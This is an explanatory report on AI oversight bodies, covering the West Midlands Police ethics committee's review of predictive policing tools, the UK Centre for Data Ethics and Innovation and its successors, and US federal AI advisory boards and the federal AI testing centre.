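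## The West Midlands Police ethics committee

The West Midlands Police ethics committee has made most of its papers public since 2019, whereas OpenAI has published almost nothing of what its well-being council told it. The English force, whose area includes Birmingham, created a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build tools that forecast, for example, where crime will occur or who is likely to reoffend. A year later the force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner (PCC), who holds the force to account, set up the committee to advise on the Lab's projects. It was the first of its kind in UK policing. Like Axon's policing board, it looked at particular tools, but it advised the police who would use them rather than a company that wanted to sell them.

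### How a project reaches the committee

Under West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the members typically include two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, four local residents, and people from a human rights group and a crime prevention organisation. The force and the commissioner's office each send a senior representative. Members receive expenses but no pay. The commissioner chooses most of them with the chief constable's agreement, and the two can jointly remove a member if they give written reasons. Marion Oswald, a professor at Northumbria University, chaired the committee from the start.

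A project goes through these steps:

1. The Lab explores the data, drafts a proposal and takes it to the force's senior managers.
2. If they approve it, the Lab must submit it to the committee, which usually meets four times a year. In very exceptional cases, such as matters of national security, the chief constable may hold a project back but must tell the commissioner why.
3. The Lab's staff present the project, answer questions and leave the room.
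4. The committee gives one of six kinds of written advice.
5. The chief constable decides. The commissioner must also consent if the project is not purely operational.
6. If they do not follow the advice, they tell the committee and ordinarily give reasons, unless secrecy prevents it.
7. If the project goes ahead, the committee later gets a chance to consider how police will act on the results, and whether the tool has worked.

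The police's promise to give reasons comes close to a duty to respond, and they have sometimes responded by refusing and explaining why. In early 2020 a committee member wanted a firm commitment that police would not give immigration authorities the results of a tool for detecting modern slavery. The project team refused, arguing that a theoretical risk to some victims did not justify leaving others unidentified.

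The commissioner's office publishes the proposals, minutes and advice, although the chief constable and commissioner decide what to withhold. A more serious limitation is that the committee sees a project only after the force's managers have backed it, so its members have to talk them out of something they already want.

On 1 July 2020 the committee considered eight projects in a video meeting scheduled for two and a half hours, or less than 20 minutes for each. The results, from West Midlands PCC's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020), show how the committee used its options.

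| Advice | Projects that received it on 1 July 2020 |
|---|---|
| A. Approve | None |
| B. Approve with minor amendments | Finding modern slavery cases in police records |
| C. Approve with major amendments | Mapping "county lines" drug networks; identifying people involved in organised exploitation |
| D. Reject | Predicting who will commit serious violence |
| E. Ask for more information | Forecasting where knife crime will occur; forecasting where violence will occur; predicting mental health incidents |
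| F. Continue or change course, for a tool already in use | None |

The Lab dropped the eighth project itself after finding that reports of community tension did not predict violence. The committee praised the decision and asked the force to bring fewer projects and evaluate them properly before starting similar ones.

### The tool that predicted serious violence

The project that the committee rejected came from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a programme that West Midlands Police led for several forces with Home Office money. West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), which the NDAS team submitted that November, describes a tool called Most Serious Violence that would give everyone already known to the police a risk score for committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. The team called it "nearly ready" for use.

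The software drew on records of crimes, custody, intelligence and organised crime groups. It counted events such as a person's past offences and the times they had been a victim. It also searched written reports for language about guns and knives, and measured how closely each person was linked to people charged with serious violence. The team trained the software on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. They left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce the risk of bias.

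Their main measure was precision, the share of people flagged as high-risk who went on to commit such an offence. They reported 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire. So of every 100 people the tool flagged in the West Midlands, 46 would have been false alarms.

The team thought this acceptable because officers would treat the score as extra information and make their own decisions. They wrote that inaccurate forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights". That was optimistic, since the scores were meant to help police and their partners decide whom to approach. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) later quoted a police representative who said the tool did affect people's right to private and family life, "with us knocking on the door".

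#### The coding error

By March 2020 the NDAS team had found a coding error in its definition of the training data, and it told the committee that the tool was "unviable" in its current form, as Futurism reported. Training data are the past cases from which software learns what to look for. If the code selects or labels those cases wrongly, the software learns from the wrong examples, and its test results can make it look far more accurate than it is.

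The 54% and 74% figures were therefore wrong. The minutes do not give corrected percentages, but a police representative told Oswald and colleagues that the real West Midlands figure was "much, much less" than 54%.

The team, not the committee, discovered the error, although the same representative recalled that committee members had constantly objected that even 54% was too low. In West Midlands PCC's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020), which prints members' comments beside the team's replies, one member praised the team for finding its own mistake. Another asked why the team had started a new version before working out why the old one had failed. The committee chose option E and asked the team to consider whether tools of this type had a deeper problem, such as police records leaving out much of what leads a person to violence.

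The team returned on 1 July with a redesigned tool that focused on the 100 people it ranked as most likely to commit serious violence. Officers would need their own justification before acting on a score. Superintendent Nick Dale of NDAS said that in early results, a version meant to help officers prioritise people under 25 was more precise than the force's existing method. Members still had concerns. One complained that they had raised the same ones from the beginning and that the project seemed to be "pushed forward no matter what", and several others agreed.

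The committee voted unanimously for option D. It wrote that the team had not explained how the tool would improve on current practice, why its accuracy was good enough, or how police would avoid treating young people unjustly. The committee advised the force to discontinue the project as things stood.

#### What ended the project

The police stopped developing the tool and never used it. The answer to the first three of the four questions is yes, because the committee's advice was specific, it arrived while the team was still working on the tool, and the work then stopped.

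The fourth question is harder to answer. The coding error alone did not end the project, because the team responded by redesigning the tool, but the new tool might also have proved too inaccurate. The police representative who described the error said the force had shelved the project "partly as a result of that". Oswald and colleagues take "that" to mean the committee's concerns, but the speaker had just mentioned the much lower accuracy and could equally have been referring to it.

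Most likely, the error ended the original tool and the committee's rejection helped end its replacement. On the scale of outcomes, this counts as a cancellation, and it is better documented than the sales that Microsoft says it refused.

The force kept trying to predict violence. West Midlands Police (2022) disclosed that in November 2021 it had started testing a tool that forecasts where knife crime will cause injuries, and that it was also trying one for serious violence. The College of Policing says such forecasts help officers decide where to patrol. They do not score individuals, but a committee member had warned in 2020 that maps of this kind could stigmatise neighbourhoods and become self-fulfilling. In September 2023 the force also brought the committee a project to identify the events that lead a person to serious violence (West Midlands Police, *Serious Violence Precursors*, 2023).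 Its stated purpose was to help the force meet a new legal duty to prevent violence, not to rank suspects.

### What the research found

Oswald and colleagues looked beyond this one case. Over six months they reviewed the committee's papers and interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the Lab and the police, and ten community group representatives. They also chose six of the Lab's projects for technical study, but could view the screens of only two tools, one of which was not among the six.

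Oswald led this study of a committee she chaired, and the commissioner's office helped to recruit interviewees. Other members of the team did the interviews and analysis, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory*. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, though the study contains plenty of criticism of the committee.

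#### Evidence of influence

The most convincing example concerns a tool that forecasts which offenders will move on to more harmful crimes. After members raised concerns about bias, the Lab removed records of police searches that had found nothing, which counts as changed conditions. Both the interviews and the Lab's briefing papers support this account. A police representative said the tool worked just as well afterwards.

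The evidence is weaker for another claim about the same tool, that the Lab took the committee's advice to restrict the data to people charged with offences. A committee member recalled this, but the papers suggest that the original version already left out people who were only suspects, so the Lab may have made that decision itself.

The interviews also show that the committee had some deterrent effect. A member of the Lab recalled responding to a project proposal by warning colleagues that the Lab was "not really prepared to stand in front of the Ethics Committee" and present it in those terms. A police representative complained that finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for permission, when the decision belonged to the chief constable. If that is accurate, some staff were acting as if the advisory committee had to approve tools before they could be used.

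#### Missing follow-up

The committee often did not learn what happened after it gave its advice. It kept a list of projects but had no fixed procedure for reviewing a tool again once police were using it, and no public document systematically recorded whether the force had followed each recommendation. One member thought there was a "tiny chance" that projects were progressing without anyone telling the committee. Another hoped that its work was more than "tick-box compliance" but could not tell for certain.

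When the Lab evaluated the offender tool's performance between September 2021 and April 2022, precision had fallen to 38%, below the 54% that members had objected to in the violence tool. The Lab reported the fall to the committee in November 2022, but the minutes of that meeting and later ones contain no comment on it.

Members may have missed it because the other figures looked good. The tool classified 92% of offenders correctly, including 93% of those who did not go on to commit high-harm crime. But most offenders do not, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If 54 of 1,000 offenders went on to commit such a crime, the tool would flag about 41 of them at the reported rates. It would also flag about 66 of the other 946, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

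The damage was probably limited, because offender managers made little use of the forecasts and a rebuilt version did much better in early tests. In June 2024 the Lab proposed adding data on suspects, partly to improve precision. Some members worried about what this would mean for the presumption of innocence.

#### Too little evidence from operational police

Members also struggled to find out what officers would do with a tool's results. The Lab's data scientists could explain how a tool worked but had no control over what happened next. The terms of reference provided for a senior police representative on the committee, but West Midlands PCC (2023) listed two people from the Lab and no operational officer among those present in September 2023. The chair asked in March 2024 whether a senior officer would attend future meetings, according to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes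 and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024).

The researchers recommended clear triggers for bringing live tools back, public records of what the advice had changed, and regular attendance by operational officers.

### Better tools or better excuses

The force welcomed the study. Assistant Chief Constable Matt Welsted said in the University of Northampton's *Northampton researchers help set the course for ethical use of artificial intelligence* that it would help police ensure their tools were "ethical and legitimate". One police representative told the researchers that the committee had "opened" their eyes to questions they had not understood at first. The same representative could not recall ignoring any of its recommendations. Others found the committee adversarial, or thought it got involved in decisions that belonged to the police.

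Some people think the police should not build predictive tools at all. A community representative told the researchers that with AI in policing "we are no longer innocent until proven guilty". To these critics, careful review can do harm by making a bad idea look respectable.

The violence tool provides some support for that view. In November 2019 the NDAS team argued for putting it into use partly because there was an "appropriate existing system of oversight, challenge, and review". The team was treating the committee's existence as a reason to trust the tool, but the tool did not work, and the accuracy figures the team relied on turned out to be wrong.

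The strength of the criticism depends on whether members can question a tool's purpose as well as its design. A police representative said of a discussion about drones that the decision to use them had "already been made" and was not for the committee. If members accepted that limit, they could only make tools more presentable. In July 2020, however, they rejected it and told the force to drop the violence project altogether. Publication also helps opponents of these tools. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *The emergence of predictive policing* credits the committee's publication rules with exposing the force's plans to repeated scrutiny in the national press.

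### The renamed panel and Microsoft Copilot

The committee continued after its founder and champion, assistant commissioner Tom McNeil, left in 2024. According to West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024), the newly re-elected commissioner, Simon Foster, wanted to make it a core function of the office. It is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel and has updated terms of reference.

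West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report* for 2024/25 covers software that searches video evidence and an AI chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number, a wider range of technology than the Lab's early forecasting tools. After panel members raised concerns, the force made the chatbot tell callers that they were not talking to a real person and let them bypass it to reach a human. If the panel's account is right, the public can notice these changes for themselves. Because an algorithm for identifying high-risk stalking cases might produce many false results, the panel also asked to see it again after further development.

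In December 2025 West Midlands Police answered an information request by pointing to the panel's published papers, and said four machine-learning models were in use. There is no sign that the force or the commissioner has since closed the panel.

The force's best-known AI failure involved a more ordinary product, the general-purpose assistant Microsoft Copilot. In 2025 the authorities barred fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match in Birmingham based on police intelligence. In January 2026 it emerged that this intelligence included false information about a football match, which Copilot had supplied. Liberty's *Predictive policing* criticises officers for not checking Copilot's output properly, and cites a parliamentary inquiry's finding that the ban had caused "serious damage to trust" in the force. By 24 February the force had an acting chief constable, Scott Green,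 according to West Midlands PCC (2026).

No public evidence shows that Copilot had ever gone before the panel. The 2024/25 annual report does not mention Copilot, but it covers only the main reviews, and the force can keep some papers confidential. The 2019 terms of reference covered only the Lab's projects and expressly excluded the rest of the force's work. The panel's remit had grown by 2025, but it still relied on someone bringing it a project, and an officer can ask Copilot a question without proposing one.

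In a letter about the government's plans for AI regulation, Oswald (2023) had argued that review should be part of how public bodies acquire technology as well as how they develop it. A review of Copilot might have led to a rule that officers trace every claim in its output to a reliable source, although they should already have been doing that with intelligence.

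## The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Marion Oswald, who chaired the West Midlands committee, also sat on the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the UK government launched in 2018 to advise ministers on AI and other uses of data. The centre helped to change government policy, but there is no well-documented case of it changing a deployment decision. The government closed its board in 2023, renamed the centre in 2024 and divided its work among other teams in 2025. In 2026 a new prime minister abolished the department that had absorbed it.

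### The promise of independence

The centre's founders expected it to become independent. In a June 2018 consultation paper, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, UK ministers promised to seek a statutory footing for it, through an act of Parliament, "as soon as possible". They called this critical to its long-term capacity, independence and authority.

Margot James, then the digital minister, told MPs that the centre was "not a new regulator". For its first year or so, it would advise the government and lead public debate. It would become "totally independent of the Government in due course", once Parliament had time to pass the legislation, according to a copy of the debate on Streetguide. She thought that only on that basis could it become a world-leading authority. That November, the government told the House of Lords that no other country had set up such a body, according to Parallel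 Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018).

The advisory board's original job was to spot gaps in the rules, set out good practice and tell ministers when they needed new policy or regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation planned to do this by studying existing regulation, reviewing particular subjects in depth and producing a regular "State of the Nation" report.

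The legislation never came. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported a former senior official at the centre as saying that staff had assumed it would get a statutory footing, or at least some distance from ministers. Instead, the government brought it entirely inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in early 2023. By then the centre had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. "They weren't invested in what we were doing," the official said.

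A statute would have made the centre harder to close, because ministers would have had to ask Parliament to repeal or amend the law. But a statute would not necessarily have forced anyone to take the centre's advice.

### From finding gaps to helping organisations adopt AI

The government appointed the first board members in November 2018, and a later group served from 2021 to 2023, with the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence as interim chair. In those years the centre concentrated on practical help for organisations adopting AI. It published a collection of "AI assurance" techniques, ways to test AI systems so that buyers and users can trust them. It also worked on a UK-US prize for technologies that protect privacy when organisations analyse data, and designed a competition for ways to reduce bias in real AI systems.

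This was only a partial change of purpose, since the centre had "innovation" in its name from the start. A good method for detecting bias may also help more people than another report on gaps in the law. Oswald praised the centre's willingness to get into the "nitty-gritty".

But a centre that finds gaps will sometimes have to tell ministers to regulate, which the government of the time was reluctant to do. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told Parliament in February 2024 that legislating too soon "could stifle innovation", UKAuthority reported. Practical guidance did not create this problem for ministers. The new board probably did not cause the shift by itself, because it was also advisory and the centre's staff worked for a department whose priority was growth.

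### The review of online targeting

In February 2020 the centre published its review of online targeting, the use of data about people to choose which posts, videos and advertisements they see. The centre asked the government to bring targeting within the scope of a planned regulator for online harms. It also recommended that independent researchers get access to platforms' data, and that platforms keep public archives of advertisements about politics, jobs, credit, housing and age-restricted products.

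Parliament adopted part of this. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from platforms, and requires platforms to consider how their algorithms spread illegal content and material harmful to children. Parliament did not give ministers a power to create rules on researchers' access to data until 2025. The Act did not require the advertising archives.

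The second of the four questions is whether the decision maker was heading the other way, and the answer counts against the centre. The government was already planning to regulate, having proposed an online harms regulator in April 2019, ten months before the review. The centre may have drawn more attention to recommendation algorithms, but campaigners and MPs were pressing for the same thing. No platform is known to have changed a particular product because of the review.

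### The review of algorithmic bias

The centre had more success with its November 2020 review of bias in algorithmic decisions, which examined recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. According to ITPro's *Industry "delighted" with UK's 'landmark' anti-bias AI standard*, the review recommended that the government require public bodies to be open about how they use algorithms in decisions about individuals.

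People in Britain had just seen why this mattered that summer, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic and an algorithm estimated pupils' grades instead. *Designing transparency for government AI* describes how the algorithm unfairly favoured private schools. Ministers abandoned the grades in August after pupils protested. This counts as a later reversal on the scale of outcomes, but the centre cannot be credited with it. The centre's first chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired Ofqual, the exam regulator responsible for the algorithm.

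In November 2021 the UK government cited the centre's review when it launched what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to explain what an algorithmic tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions. The centre developed the standard with the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office. The review had recommended making disclosure compulsory, but the government began with a voluntary pilot.

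Few central departments used the standard at first. A former board member was "really quite surprised and disappointed" that ministers did not promote it in their March 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

#### When the record became mandatory

Accounts differ on when publishing a record became compulsory, partly because the government introduced the requirement in steps. In February 2024 it announced that departments would have to use the standard, as reported in UKAuthority's *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard*. The next month, officials opened a new online repository and revised the template to separate information about models from information about datasets. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) explained that this separation would make it easier to describe one off-the-shelf model that several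 bodies use for different purposes.

Later that year DSIT said the standard was "now mandatory for all departments", in a press report that Patient Safety Learning reposted. A critic in the same report complained that public bodies were rapidly rolling out tools without publishing information about them. A batch of records followed in December, including one for a Foreign Office tool that helps staff send information faster to Britons who need help abroad (Horton, 2024, *Government putting AI to work across its departments*).

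*Designing transparency for government AI* dates the mandate to 2025 instead, and says it covers not only departments but also arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations, such as agencies and regulators, that work at some distance from ministers. The dates probably differ because one is when the rule was announced and the other is when it was put into practice.

According to UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*, the rule applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people, with narrow exemptions. It is government policy, not law. Councils and police forces, including the West Midlands force, can publish records but do not have to.

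#### How many records exist

Public bodies had published 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found 136 records that year from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each, with DSIT and the Department for Work and Pensions publishing the most. The two sources may have counted different things.

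The government also met its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every qualifying tool that departments had identified by March 2025. This is progress, given how few records departments had published in 2023. But the promise did not cover arm's-length bodies or tools that departments identified later, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a department has overlooked a qualifying tool.

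#### Effects on policy and on particular tools

The centre has a strong claim to have influenced policy. It made a specific recommendation, and ministers first chose a weaker version, then moved most of the way towards the original. Other people wanted transparency too, and the exam scandal might have led to some kind of rule anyway. But the centre helped write the standard that departments now have to use, so its influence on the details is hard to dispute.

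There is much less evidence of an effect on deployment decisions. A department must describe its tool, but the standard gives no outside body the power to approve or refuse it. The records could still change tools indirectly, because officials who have to explain how they tested a tool may notice that they have not tested it properly, and critics can use a published record to object.

The Open Government Partnership reports that members of the public wanted specialists to be able to examine the records on their behalf, and did not expect to look for the records themselves. No well-known case has all three things needed to credit the standard with changing a tool: a published record, an objection based on that record, and a later change that the department had not already planned.

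### The quiet end of the advisory board

The government closed the centre's advisory board on 9 September 2023. It made no public announcement and edited the board's web page without sending subscribers an email alert. The Record first reported the closure later that month, and its headline used the word "sacked" for the government's removal of the board's eight experts.

DSIT disputed that the members had been sacked. It said they had served fixed terms, and that it would now consult a wider group of experts "beyond a formal Board structure". A department source told Computing (*UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*) that the members had served their terms in full and engaged positively with the changes.

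The members' accounts were less positive. Lawrence told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the decision and that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. Another member, who learned in August that the board would close, told Computer Weekly that there was "certainly an option for the board to continue", but praised the centre's staff for taking account of the board's advice.

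Both sides are probably right about the facts. The members' terms had ended, and the government chose not to reappoint them or recruit new ones. On 26 September the centre thanked the board in a post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). Several former members praised its work in the post, and Oswald wrote that the transparency standard deserved "to be more widely known and adopted". She also referred to the "disbanding" of the board, a word the centre avoided.

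DSIT's plan to consult individual experts had some merit, because eight people cannot cover every subject and a specialist may give better advice on, say, medical imaging. But officials decide when to call an expert and what to ask, whereas a standing board can raise a subject that nobody in government wants to discuss. The old board also kept minutes, and its members came through the normal public appointments process. One member thought their varied backgrounds and expertise had helped to make the centre independent.

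#### The shift to frontier AI

Some critics were suspicious of the timing. The government was preparing to host an international AI safety summit that November, and had just appointed an advisory board for its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of today's AI Security Institute. The taskforce had £100 million to study severe risks from the most advanced models, such as their potential to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

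A former board member suggested to Computer Weekly that politicians find it easier to discuss future catastrophes than current uses of AI, because examining current uses means scrutinising government policies and how officials carry them out, which "can raise tricky issues". Natalie Cramp, chief executive of the data company Profusion, told Computing that the closure was another sign that the government lacked a coherent strategy for data and AI.

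The first criticism is plausible about where ministers' attention went, but it does not prove that the taskforce replaced the board. The two did different work, and the government could afford both. Political convenience alone did not make research on severe risks a waste of money. The more serious problem was that the board closed while departments were still ignoring the transparency standard, so its members could no longer complain about this as a group.

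### The new name and the break-up

On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) said the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission" of developing tools for the responsible adoption of AI. The government also dropped the name of the Office for AI, a separate policy team, saying that AI was now central to the whole department.

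The new name described the staff's work by then more accurately, but it dropped the word "ethics" and any suggestion that this was an independent centre. On the same day, the government announced in its response to the consultation on the AI white paper that departments would have to use the transparency standard, accepting the main part of the centre's best-known recommendation.

The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. In January 2025 DSIT moved its work on public-sector AI and algorithmic transparency into an expanded Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services. Its work on AI assurance went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the researchers who studied public attitudes joined a team on digital inclusion.

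According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the department wanted its specialists "close to work to drive adoption". Microsoft defended breaking up its Ethics and Society team in much the same way. The department's approach had a similar weakness, because the specialists now worked in teams whose main task was to increase the use of AI. The government also promised a new outside body, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel.

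### The Responsible AI Advisory Panel

The government kept that promise, though slowly. The Government Digital Service called for members in July 2025 (*DSIT seeks AI experts for new Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, 2025), and the panel first met on 2 March 2026, nearly two and a half years after the old board closed.

The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* lists an independent chair, Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data, and 14 other members. They include people from the Trades Union Congress, Lloyds Banking Group and the parenting website Mumsnet, and Neil Lawrence, who served on an earlier board that the government closed without consulting him. Members help decide what the panel works on, according to the service's *Role specification for external panel members*, so they have more freedom than experts whom officials call in to answer a question.

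The Responsible AI Advisory Panel is advisory and temporary. Its first term lasts one year from its first meeting, though the government can extend it (Hill, 2025, *UK seeks applicants for Responsible AI Advisory Panel*). In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026), the chair described it as a pilot and "not a governance body", and said it could not certify that public bodies were using AI responsibly. This modest description is sensible because it makes it harder for a department to use the panel's existence as proof that a tool is safe, as the West Midlands violence team did with its ethics committee.

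#### What the panel has examined

The panel is closer to deployment decisions than the old centre usually was. At its first meeting, members discussed which questions they should routinely ask teams that build or use AI, according to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary minutes* (2026).

By the panel's second meeting, on 3 June, two subgroups had already met the team behind Gov Voice, a programme to use voice AI in government call centres. Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026) records that members wanted officials to measure public trust and results for callers as well as efficiency. Members also discussed AI tutors for school pupils, raising child safety, the role of parents and the need for strong evidence before the government expands the tutoring programme.

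Tennison found that public bodies often struggle to test chatbots because they have no collection of past questions with correct answers to compare the output against. Warning users that a chatbot makes mistakes might be enough for a company, but wrong advice from a public body can harm the person who receives it and damage trust in public services.

The panel gave its advice early enough to be useful, while Gov Voice and the tutoring tools were still in development. But the published summaries record what members discussed, not what the project teams changed afterwards, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Gov Voice will work differently because of the panel. GDS could settle this by publishing each recommendation with the team's reply, as DeepMind Health did with its reviewers. Tennison plans an independent final report at the end of the first term, which could include the same information.

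### After the technology department

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported on 21 July that it was unclear where GDS would go. The next day the government moved it to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the Cabinet Office became responsible for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. Science and innovation went to the business department.

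The government argued that technology was a foundation for industry, culture and public services rather than a separate sector, so each function should sit where it could have the most direct effect. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that experts were divided. The reorganisation dispersed the old centre's work for the second time in 18 months.

| The centre's former work | Where it went in January 2025 | What happened in July 2026 |
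|---|---|---|
| Transparency records and responsible AI in public services | GDS | GDS went to the culture department, but AI adoption in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office |
| AI assurance | AI Opportunities Unit | AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office and innovation to the business department; the fact sheet does not mention assurance |
| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team | The fact sheet does not mention this research |

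Some of the work continued until shortly before the break-up. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

The panel belongs to GDS, which now answers to the culture secretary, but it advises on the use of AI in public services, which the Cabinet Office now leads. It was also supposed to advise DSIT's ministers, whose posts no longer exist. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet does not mention it, and the government does not appear to have announced that the panel has closed or moved. Tennison's post of 18 June is the latest public sign of its work, although at its earlier pace a third meeting would have been due in about September. Its first term runs until March 2027, so its final report is not yet overdue.

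In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights returned to the question that the government had given the centre in 2018. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The committee warned that this creates gaps that can leave people harmed and without redress.

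## US federal AI advisory boards and the federal testing centre

British ministers promised to give the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation a basis in statute but never did. Two US advisory bodies give some idea of how much difference a statute would have made. The Department of Homeland Security set up an AI board on a president's orders, and the next administration ended it on its first day in office. Congress created a similar body, the National AI Advisory Committee, by law. The committee still formally exists but has done little in public since then. A third body, a Commerce Department testing centre that has had three names in three years, still examines new AI models for dangerous abilities but cannot stop a company from releasing them.

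### Why federal committees can only advise

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most committees through which outsiders advise the US government. It limits these committees to giving advice unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. The president or a federal officer must decide what to do about their recommendations, and so remains answerable for the result.

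The Act requires more openness than most companies allow their panels. Agencies must file a charter for each committee, balance its membership and normally hold its meetings in public. When a presidential advisory committee publishes a report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what the administration will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing. The Act sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

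Congress lets the Homeland Security secretary exempt the department's committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This made little difference to the powers of the department's AI board, because its only role under the order that created it was to provide advice, information and recommendations.

### The Homeland Security board

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, airports and pipelines. In April 2024 the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, named 22 members to the AI Safety and Security Board. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Delta Air Lines, along with the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, several civil rights leaders and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

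Several of the board's members could have carried out its advice themselves. Sam Altman at OpenAI and Satya Nadella at Microsoft did not need a federal official's permission to delay a product. But executives have an interest in recommending what their companies already do.

The board's main product was a voluntary framework, which the department published in November 2024. It divided responsibility for safe AI among five groups. Cloud companies, for example, were to watch for suspicious activity in their data centres. AI developers were to test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of the riskier models, and infrastructure operators were to be open about how they used AI. No part of the framework is known to have become a binding federal rule or to have made a company change or delay a product.

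Donald Trump took office two months later, on 20 January 2025, and revoked Biden's order that day. Also that day, the acting Homeland Security secretary ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources. This ended the AI board after about nine months. The same instruction removed the members of a board investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks, so it was not aimed specifically at AI.

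### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created the older committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The commerce secretary appoints its members, who advise the president. The first 27 joined in 2022 under Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI. Her deputy was James Manyika of Google, who later helped explain why the company had dropped its ban on weapons work. Another member, Liz O'Sullivan, had complained in 2019 about companies that wanted oversight with no authority to restrain them.

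The committee's main output was a long report in May 2023, followed by shorter papers on subjects such as police use of AI. The report's recommendation that each agency have a chief responsible AI officer arguably became a binding rule. Biden's order called for chief AI officers in October 2023, and in March 2024 the White House budget office gave agencies 60 days to name them. The Trump administration kept the requirement when it rewrote the guidance in April 2025.

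The committee's advice was specific and came before the decision, but the government was already moving in that direction. An order from Trump's first term had told agencies to name officials responsible for AI, and senators were also proposing chief AI officers in 2023. The committee can therefore claim only part of the credit for the rule. The rule binds agencies rather than AI companies, and it settles who manages an agency's AI without deciding whether the agency should use a particular tool.

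#### What the statute protected

Trump could not abolish this committee by revoking an executive order. The law exempts it from the two-year limit that applies to most advisory committees and requires it to report at least every three years. In January 2025 its members prepared recommendations for the incoming administration. There is little public record of its work since then.

Congress had created a committee to advise the president on AI, but the president did not have to ask for its advice. When Trump wanted a report on AI's risks in 2026, he commissioned it from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology instead, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

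The statute therefore protected the committee's legal existence much better than its work. A commerce secretary can stop such a body's work by leaving seats empty or not calling meetings, which attracts less attention than abolishing it. A stronger statute could set deadlines for appointments and let members call their own meetings.

A statute may now offer less protection than it once did, even to bodies with binding power. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of these decisions, *Slaughter*, arose from Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Garcia and Siegel Singh instead propose that a federal clearinghouse assign accredited private auditors to AI companies,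 so that the companies cannot choose their own.

### A safety institute with three names

The Commerce Department's testing centre is a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It has its own technical staff, whereas the two committees consisted of outsiders who met occasionally. But its findings, like the committees' advice, are not binding, and companies that receive them do not have to act on them.

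The federal testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) traces the institute to Biden's 2023 order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

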